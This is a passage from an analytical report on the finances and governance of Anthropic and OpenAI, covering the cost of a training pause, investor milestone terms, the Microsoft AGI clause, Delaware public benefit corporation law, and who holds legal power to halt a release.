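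The bills matter more if the slowdown lasts. On these assumptions, Anthropic would need average quarterly revenue of about $23 billion to cover its costs over the first year, 36% above the third-quarter figure. From October 2027 it would need nearly $35 billion a quarter, about twice the third-quarter figure, even if it signed no further contracts and its other costs never rose. A six-month halt to sales in 2028 would use about $69 billion, 50% more than one in 2026.

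A pause in 2028 could still be easier to afford than one in 2026 if sales have grown enough by then. Anthropic has projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes Australia. Flat sales at that level would more than cover average computing bills of about $116 billion a year. Slowing down is dangerous after the larger bills begin and before the revenue to pay them arrives. A lab can't know how long that period will last, or whether it will end.

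OpenAI starts from a weaker position than Anthropic. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If sales and costs stayed flat for six months, it would lose about $22 billion, compared with $12.4 billion of cash for Anthropic, although the two measures differ slightly. If sales stopped and costs didn't change, OpenAI's loss would be about $42 billion. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027. If sales stayed at $50 billion a year, it would take in $25 billion over six months, roughly half of what that forecast implies. OpenAI's cash balance isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how many months it could last.

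### What a paused lab can do with its machines

Anthropic could use its training machines for other work during a pause, because it runs all its computing as one shared pool. The table instead assumes they would stand idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, free users for up to another 7%, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%. OpenAI's split may be similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, in February 2026 the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models, with training making up nearly $440 billion of that.

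Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7 of revenue. If computing were split the same way, about $23 billion of the six-month bill would go to training and research. Moving a tenth of that capacity to customers would bring in about $16 billion before fees to sales partners if they paid at the same rate, which is more than the shortfall in the flat-sales case.

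Switching machines from training to serving customers helps only if there is unmet demand. Anthropic had such demand in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of extra short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long contracts, because customers wanted more than it could supply. A training pause would have freed machines for those customers. But if sales are flat because a rival has a better model, the lab has no customers for the extra machines. Switching therefore helps most at the start of a pause, while the lab's existing models are still competitive.

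A lab could also rent spare capacity to others, if its contracts allow it. SpaceX, for example, leased machines to Anthropic while training its own model. The high price of short-term computing in autumn 2026 suggests that a single lab would have found customers, at least for recent chips. The evidence on older chips is mixed. Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft declined to renew its rental of some older Nvidia chips from Oracle because they no longer met its specifications. Oracle replied that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price.

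If the labs paused together, they would worry less about losing ground to a rival, but they would find it much harder to rent out their idle machines. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's ledger, so a joint pause would put their spare machines on a market without its two biggest customers.

Anthropic could delay or avoid some of these payments. Nscale charges only for capacity it has delivered, and either side can end most of Anthropic's $41 billion contract with another provider, Lambda, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. Anthropic would save the most by giving up SpaceX's machines. Once the initial periods are over, it could give 90 days' notice and then stop paying about $3.1 billion a month, saving $18.6 billion over the following six months. It would then have fewer machines for serving customers or resuming training,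 and it might not get them back.

### Who else loses if a lab stops paying

Suppliers and lenders have turned many of the labs' promises into debts of their own. Anthropic has no credit rating, as Capacity pointed out, so lenders want a more established company to back it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement for one batch of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.

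If Anthropic defaults, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. Sale proceeds first repay the lenders of $30 billion in senior debt, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion are repaid last and have no guarantee from Broadcom, so they charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt.

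The data centres have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them for Anthropic's use, and Google promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack, the intermediary, stops paying rent.

A larger deal followed in October, when a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA thought TPUs would be riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies are set up to use them.

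These arrangements protect lenders against default, but a pause alone isn't a default. As long as Anthropic pays its rent, it bears the whole cash cost of a pause, and suppliers lose only potential new orders. The cost reaches Broadcom, Google and the lenders if Anthropic runs out of money, which would happen in 2029 at the earliest under the flat-sales assumptions.

Slower growth can make borrowing more expensive well before then. Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, and the interest rate on those notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions.

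The guarantees also give suppliers a reason to want a lab's revenue to keep growing, though not necessarily its training. Broadcom's guarantee is safer if Anthropic stops training and uses the machines to serve customers than if it keeps training and runs short of cash. Oracle's exposure is more concentrated, since all of its roughly $300 billion in AIStockWire's ledger comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI stalled for long, Oracle would need to find other tenants for a very large amount of capacity.

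### Whether financial pressure reduces safety spending

Bills that strain a lab's finances could make it less careful, but no study has measured this at AI labs. The closest evidence comes from workplace injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined injury records for individual American workplaces with their owners' financial accounts to test whether injuries rise when a company finds it harder to fund its spending, as one would expect if managers cut spending on maintenance, training and supervision.

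Injury rates were higher when companies carried more debt. But badly run companies may have both heavy debts and dangerous workplaces, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at changes in cash flow, using several methods to isolate the effect of money. Injury rates rose after cash flow fell and dropped after it improved. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so the savings on safety weren't obviously good for shareholders either.

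The study supports the last step of the argument from valuations to racing, that managers under financial pressure take less care. It can't be used to estimate how much less care an AI lab would take, because injuries are far more frequent than the rare catastrophes labs test for, and lab managers can't save much money by cutting safety tests if nearly all their spending goes on machines. They are more tempted to save time, since releasing a model a month earlier brings in an extra month's revenue.

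The companies that cut back on safety in Cohn and Wardlaw's study were short of money. Their evidence suggests that a lab with plenty of cash should be under less pressure to economise on safety than a poorer one, so a high valuation may make a lab more careful for a while. Anthropic had plenty at the end of 2026, when, as Mowshowitz pointed out, it still held $131 billion of the roughly $141 billion it had raised before its listing. The pressure comes later, if the lab has used the money to sign contracts it can pay for only by growing rapidly and the growth doesn't arrive. OpenAI was closer to that position in early December, when its sales were flat and, according to Freedom Bunker, it was still struggling to close a funding round.

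## What investors' contracts tie to deadlines and milestones

Investors often promise a lab more money than they pay upfront. A lab that needs the rest for its computing bills can lose some of it by missing a deadline, even if the investor has no seat on the board. How much this encourages racing depends on what the lab has to do by the deadline. Most published conditions concern corporate events, such as a restructuring or a stock market listing, which a lab could complete even if it stopped all training. If any investor ties payments to technical speed, those terms are probably among the ones companies have kept secret.

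### How a contract can make delay expensive

Most simply, an investor can split an investment into tranches and pay each one only when a date arrives or the lab meets a condition. An investor can also pay at the start through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares when a specified event happens. If the event hasn't happened by a conversion deadline, the loan may remain a debt, and an investor with a repayment right can ask for its money back. Price protection gives an investor extra shares if the lab later sells or lists shares for less than the investor paid.

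When an investor's payment depends on meeting a deadline, the cost of a pause depends on how close the lab is to that deadline. Suppose an investor will pay $10 billion if a lab finishes a new model by 31 December. If the lab is six months ahead of schedule, a one-month pause delays the payment by a month, which costs about $83 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. If the lab expects to finish on 20 December, the same pause loses it the whole $10 billion. Even a two-week test would then miss the deadline, so managers have a strong reason to skip it.

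A lab that loses a $10 billion tranche keeps the shares it would have sold, so it loses less than $10 billion. If other investors will pay as much for those shares, the lab loses only some time. If the share price has risen since the lab signed the contract, it may even gain by selling to someone else. The lab loses most when the price has fallen or nobody else wants to buy.

### OpenAI's deadlines for restructuring

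OpenAI's for-profit arm used to cap its investors' returns, and new investors wanted ordinary shares instead. Press reports in October 2024 said that investors in OpenAI's just-closed $6.6 billion funding round could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. OpenAI has not published the contract, so the evidence for this repayment right is weaker than for the deadline that followed.

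That deadline came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, which agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of it on to other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), $10 billion would arrive in April. The December payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", which meant replacing its rules for dividing profits among investors, and $10 billion if it had not. OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances, to complete the change.

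If OpenAI had missed the deadline to reorganise, the total investment would have fallen from $40 billion to $20 billion. It reorganised in October 2025, about two months early. SoftBank confirmed in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that it paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December.

SoftBank's published condition did not require OpenAI to build a better model. OpenAI could have stopped all training in 2025 and still collected the full amount, as long as it finished the restructuring. A serious accident might have made the restructuring harder to complete, which gave OpenAI a reason to be careful.

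The deadline put pressure on the decision about how to govern OpenAI, which affects who can order a pause. It probably also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position in the talks to amend its partnership with OpenAI, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if those talks dragged on. The companies amended the partnership so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

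SoftBank's next investment had no such condition, and OpenAI did not have to hit any target to get the money. SoftBank promised $30 billion in three equal tranches, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, subject only to customary closing conditions, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). A listing could bring the later dates forward. SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion for the July payment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). That debt may well have made SoftBank want OpenAI's value to rise quickly.

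### Amazon's secret milestones for OpenAI

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI on 31 March and another $35 billion later. Two days before the signing, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a public listing. The parties were still negotiating then.

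The signed terms confirm the listing condition but not the AGI one. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon must buy the remaining shares when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists in the United States, whichever comes first. Amazon may also buy them sooner. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028.

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) gives OpenAI two business days to report a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon then has five business days to pay. Amazon attached the contract to its filing but removed the definition of this milestone, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a test score, a revenue figure, a product launch or something else.

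Sam Altman's comment on the deal is compatible with The Information's report. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was not AGI. But a deal can pay out when AGI is reached without ending then.

The published numbers show how much the milestone might matter to OpenAI. Amazon agreed to buy 50,895,254 shares for just under $35 billion, or about $688 each, a price that stays the same after a listing. OpenAI's reported valuation rose by about 47% between March and November 2026. If its share price rose as much, and Amazon had not yet bought any of these shares, OpenAI would be selling shares worth about $51 billion for $35 billion.

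On those figures, OpenAI would do better to sell the shares to someone else, but a buyer may be hard to find. OpenAI had already scaled back its November round after reassessing investors' appetite, according to Nairametrics (2026). A guaranteed $35 billion might be worth having even at a poor price. Amazon has little reason to pay early, since its price is fixed and it can keep its cash in the meantime, so reaching the milestone could bring OpenAI the money months or years sooner.

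A stock market listing would also trigger Amazon's payment. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, as The Paypers (2026) noted, but later postponed its plans. The confidential filing did not oblige Amazon to pay. The contract first requires OpenAI to notify Amazon that it intends to list, and payment is due four weeks after that notice or five business days after a public S-1 filing, whichever is later. A training pause wouldn't prevent OpenAI from meeting these conditions, but it could make managers reluctant to list, because companies usually prefer to go public while sales are growing.

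The contract also protects Amazon if OpenAI later sells new shares cheaply. If such a sale makes the other preferred shares from the same round convertible into more ordinary shares, Amazon's shares get the same adjustment, including those it hasn't bought yet. The formula is in a separate document. In the harshest version of such terms, a later sale at $550 a share would let each $688 preferred share convert into 1.25 ordinary shares. Amazon would then hold about 91 million ordinary shares instead of 73 million, diluting staff and other shareholders without the same protection.

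A pause that lowered the share price could therefore cost employees more than it cost Amazon. But at the November valuation, the price would have to fall by almost a third to reach what Amazon agreed to pay.

### Milestones for Anthropic

In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The milestones are not public. By July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested $13.3 billion in total and still had up to $30 billion to pay (Fortune, 2026).

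As part of the deal, Anthropic also promised to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google. If the milestones measure how much of that capacity Anthropic uses, it could meet them while its training was paused by serving more customers, but it couldn't if they measure the performance of new models. Missing the milestones would not have threatened Anthropic's survival, because $30 billion was less than a quarter of the cash it held at the end of September 2026.

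In April, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if it met "commercial milestones", according to a CNBC report cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That wording suggests the milestones are based on sales or cloud spending, not research results. Delaying a release could make Anthropic miss a sales target, but a short pause in training probably wouldn't if its existing models were still selling well.

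Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at valuations above $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Whether the later $20 billion would be invested at the same valuation is not public. If so, Anthropic would have little financial reason to hurry towards milestones that let Amazon buy shares at less than half the market price.

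Amazon put $10 billion into Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock between April and June 2026, according to Amazon's accounts as reported in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). That is twice the immediate payment announced in April, so either Anthropic had already met some of the milestones or Amazon had bought the extra shares on other terms.

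Another part of Amazon's support depends on milestones that Amazon itself must meet. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the filings, describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, so it would end in May 2029. On this description, Anthropic could pause training without losing access to the credit, as long as Amazon kept delivering capacity.

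Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Fortune said the conversion terms were undisclosed. Any deadline in them had probably stopped mattering by late October 2026, when Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's notes had in effect already converted into shares.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was the clearest case of an investor's rights depending on a technical achievement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested. OpenAI needed money for computing and offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could therefore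 raise money from a large company without promising that company control of the most powerful systems.

OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars, particularly because OpenAI's own board could declare that AGI had arrived. If the board wanted to be free of Microsoft, it had a reason to declare AGI early, though OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

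A 2023 agreement reportedly made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Technical capability alone would not be enough. But the reported wording required only the ability to generate these profits, so OpenAI might have claimed AGI based on a forecast, before earning them.

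The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. It also reduced how much Microsoft could lose from such a declaration, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

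Three of Microsoft's benefits still depended on AGI:

- OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI said it would make the payments over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud service had exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through a programming interface until AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. These methods did not include model weights or the code for running models, which Microsoft would keep, according to Windows Central.

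Early verification of AGI would have helped OpenAI mainly by ending the revenue share. At OpenAI's autumn 2026 sales of about $50 billion a year, each percentage point of revenue was worth $500 million a year. Microsoft would have lost those payments, but because it owned 27% of OpenAI, its net loss would have been about 73 cents for each dollar OpenAI saved. Microsoft would also have gained a little freedom, because until AGI was declared, the agreement limited how much computing power it could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology.

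In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the remaining contract terms that depended on AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause was gone, which is correct for the revenue share. However, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI mentioned the confidential research methods in its announcement, so a declaration of AGI before 2030 could still affect Microsoft's rights to those methods.

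| Terms | Who gains from an early declaration of AGI | Who gains from a late one |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, which keeps its later technology from Microsoft | Microsoft, which keeps its commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only once its systems can earn about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft, which keeps its rights until then |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, which stops sharing revenue and can sell through other clouds | Microsoft, which collects for longer and keeps research access until 2030 at the latest |
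| April 2026 | Neither, except perhaps OpenAI over research methods | Neither, except perhaps Microsoft over research methods |

Until April 2026, the contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner. Microsoft earned money from better models before any declaration of AGI, so the contract did not give it a reason to want slower research. It could want both rapid progress and a late declaration.

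When Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that people might later date AGI to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right. The April terms may even give OpenAI a reason to delay a little, because it owes Microsoft nothing on sales after 2030. That benefit disappears if OpenAI reaches the cap first, and it is small compared with the income OpenAI would lose by delaying.

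### Whether any contract punishes a safety pause

None of the published terms charges a lab for a safety pause as such. The table separates the conditions by what they reward.

| Investment | What releases the money | What it rewards | Could a training pause alone lose the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 round | Restructuring within two years, as reported | A corporate event | No |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2025 | Restructuring by the end of 2025 | A corporate event | No |
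| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | Fixed dates, or earlier at a listing | Mostly nothing; perhaps an early listing | No, on the published terms |
| Amazon in OpenAI, $35 billion | Secret milestones, a US listing or Amazon's own choice | A listing, and something unknown | Unknown |
| Google in Anthropic, $30 billion | Secret milestones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon in Anthropic, up to $20 billion | "Commercial milestones", as reported | Probably sales or cloud spending | Only if it slowed sales or spending |

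The three investments with undisclosed milestones total up to $85 billion, although Amazon may already have paid some of its share. The Microsoft revenue share was the only published term that clearly rewarded reaching a technical goal, but it no longer does.

Amazon's contract with OpenAI could indirectly penalize a pause in OpenAI's work through terms that are not public. Amazon doesn't have to pay while an unresolved "Specified Event" blocks the purchase, but the companies removed the definition of that event from the public copy, along with two conditions about their commercial agreements. The event might be a lawsuit, a dispute with another partner, or a long interruption to OpenAI's work. The whole $35 billion commitment also ends if either company validly terminates their joint collaboration agreement, which GeekWire noted is not public. If that agreement requires OpenAI to deliver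 new models by certain dates, a pause could put the investment at risk.

Amazon's published conditions require that, at each purchase, OpenAI's earlier statements about its business still be true, apart from errors too minor to have a "Material Adverse Effect". A pause of a few weeks would be unlikely to breach that standard. But if a long halt badly damaged OpenAI's business, Amazon might argue that it no longer had to pay, when OpenAI most needed the money.

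## Who has the legal power to stop or slow a lab

Investors' published terms leave a lab mostly free to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives that decision to the board of directors. Very little in the law would stop a board from pausing or force it to pause.

### What directors owe shareholders

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. They can consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

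Courts rarely enforce this duty against particular business decisions, although it sounds like a legal duty to race. Under the business judgement rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and meant to benefit the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise. The words "long-term" also allow a board to say that an accident would cost the company more than a delay, and no court is likely to redo the estimate.

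Directors get into legal trouble when they admit to pursuing something other than shareholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist defended a plan to block a takeover by saying it protected the site's public-service culture. The court struck the plan down because the founders couldn't connect it to shareholder value.

Index funds also cannot insist on caution on the grounds that a disaster would hurt their other holdings. A Meta shareholder argued in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) that directors should consider the harm a company does to its shareholders' wider portfolios. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to its shareholders as owners of that company.

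### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company meant to produce a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

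Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It doesn't set their relative weights. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself make a director conflicted.

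Suppose a lab has finished a model that would sell well, but its board delays the release for a year while researchers investigate signs of dangerous behaviour. At late 2026 rates, a year of flat sales would use about $25 billion of Anthropic's cash. The directors' protection from a lawsuit would depend mainly on what they read before deciding and what reason they recorded for the delay.

| What the directors did | Ordinary company | PBC |
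|---|---|---|
| Read the test results and judged that an accident would cost the company more than the delay | Protected | Protected |
| Read the results, expected the delay to lower long-term value, and delayed anyway to protect the public | Exposed | Protected |
| Delayed without reading the results | Exposed | Exposed |
| Read the results and released the model to keep up with a rival | Protected | Protected |

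PBC status changes the answer only in the second row. The board of an ordinary company could often reach the same decision by recording the first reason, so in practice PBC status lets directors state their real reason. It also lets them pause when they believe that pausing will cost shareholders money even in the long run, which matters if the lab would lose a large prize by waiting.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form protects directors who choose speed as much as directors who choose caution. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so someone who fears harm from a model cannot sue them for weighing that benefit badly against shareholders' interests. Section 367 allows only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares to bring such a case. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than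 2%. At Anthropic's record December price, $2 million is about 16,400 shares, which many funds could easily hold.

A public benefit corporation must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

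Delaware law is harder on boards that don't monitor safety at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people, for allegedly having no system to monitor food safety. A lab's directors could face a similar claim if they received no reports on dangerous capabilities, but they would be much harder to sue if they read the reports and released the model anyway.

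#### The first ruling on a sale of control

Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs were listed or about to list in 2026, but courts had said little about their directors' duties, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. The first written ruling on a change of control came in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing*, which concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), MPower needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to comply with its loan agreements. Two lenders that already owned about 25% of the company offered new money in return for the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Converting the debt would have raised the lenders' stake to about 85%, and the deal let them name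 a majority of the board. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of independent directors hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer.

In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), because it conflicts with the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. He dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had criticised only the search for a better price and hadn't alleged that the directors ignored the other interests. He left open whether a court could still review a PBC board's balancing in a sale of control for reasonableness.

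The ruling helps a cautious lab refuse a high bid from a buyer who would abandon its precautions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty if they had rejected Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they thought he was the wrong owner.

When MPower ran short of cash, its lenders obtained the right to take control, and public benefit corporation (PBC) law protected the directors who agreed to this. A lab that can't pay its computing bills could lose control in the same way, however carefully its directors balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit.

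### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic has five classes of shares, but control rests largely with the holders of two individual shares that carry no economic rights. One of these, the Class F share, carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and belongs to Founder LLC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Founder LLC's members are seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The seven own only about 13% of the existing shares.

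Each of the seven has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share, so any four can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Some decisions need more than four votes. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees without a financial stake in the company. News reports often state that the Trust elects a majority of the board, but its power over one of those seats is incomplete. The charter that Anthropic filed with its S-1 imposes additional approval requirements for that seat, as Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted. La Nación's account of the filing explains how Anthropic fills the seven seats:

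- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
- Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1% decides the result.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. La Nación expected the founders to control this committee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls three of the seven board seats on its own, and it can replace a majority of the board only if the nominating committee agrees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that another party controls. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect a board majority, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. This gives a founder a say over the fourth seat that the Trust needs for its majority.

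The Trust also works too indirectly to stop a release at short notice. It can't fire the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it doesn't manage the company. To stop a release against management's wishes, it would have to replace directors and wait for the new board to act.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, gives the Trust one direct power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger already posed by other AI systems, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, Sharma noted. That claim is one of the main ways a lab can justify racing, so the Trust has a veto where it may matter most. However,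 Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, and the veto applies only if somebody acknowledges that the argument depends on rivals.

#### Who can overrule the Trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, describes a failsafe that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time. Fried and Reiter (2026) call this a "kill switch" for investors in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, although its full details were not public when they wrote.

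Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. NDTV Profit describes a separate Class E share for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes only on limited matters, probably including whether to overrule the Trust. If so, outside investors can't remove the Trust by themselves, and the trustees are most at risk in a dispute where the founders and staff are on the same side.

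Outside investors would also find it hard to defend the Trust. To enforce the Trust's agreement in court, shareholders need at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the Trust and the Class F share. They must have held it for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. If every existing share carried a vote, 10% would have cost about $160 billion at the December price. The actual figure is lower because Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares, but it is still far above the $2 million needed to sue over the balancing duty. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement.

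Four founders who agree currently have more say over Anthropic's speed than the Trust does. Caution therefore depends on their judgement, but they are also protected if they choose to pause, because no coalition of public investors can vote them out. The balance shifts if they leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back the Class F share after another 450 days, according to Libnanews. The Trust would keep its seats, and Class A shareholders would vote on the rest. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors at once.

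### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI has no equivalent of the founders' Class F share. Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and can remove them. The foundation held only about a quarter of the company's shares after the restructuring, but special voting rights give it this power over the board.

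OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring in court. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding. The main conditions on safety were these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
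- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, did not sit on both boards.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

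The first condition goes further than PBC law because it sets a single priority for the decisions most relevant to racing, instead of having directors balance several interests. The committee also has more direct power than the Trust, because it can order a halt without replacing a director. However, the published condition mentions releases, so it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run.

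| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board? | The Trust three directors, the founders' vote three, and both have a say over the seventh | The Foundation, all of them |
| Who can halt a release? | Management and the board; the Trust only in the case its safety framework describes | Management, the board and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Can investors remove the mission body? | Not by themselves, on Mowshowitz's reading | No |
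| Who outside the company can enforce the arrangement? | Holders of 10% of the relevant votes | The two attorneys general |

OpenAI's arrangement also has weaknesses. Most of the people who supervise the company on the Foundation's behalf can also sit on the company's board, so they may be asked to overrule a decision they helped make. Enforcement depends on two elected officials who have other priorities and limited knowledge of the models. They could also agree to relax the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for this if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

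#### Whether a strong guardian helps

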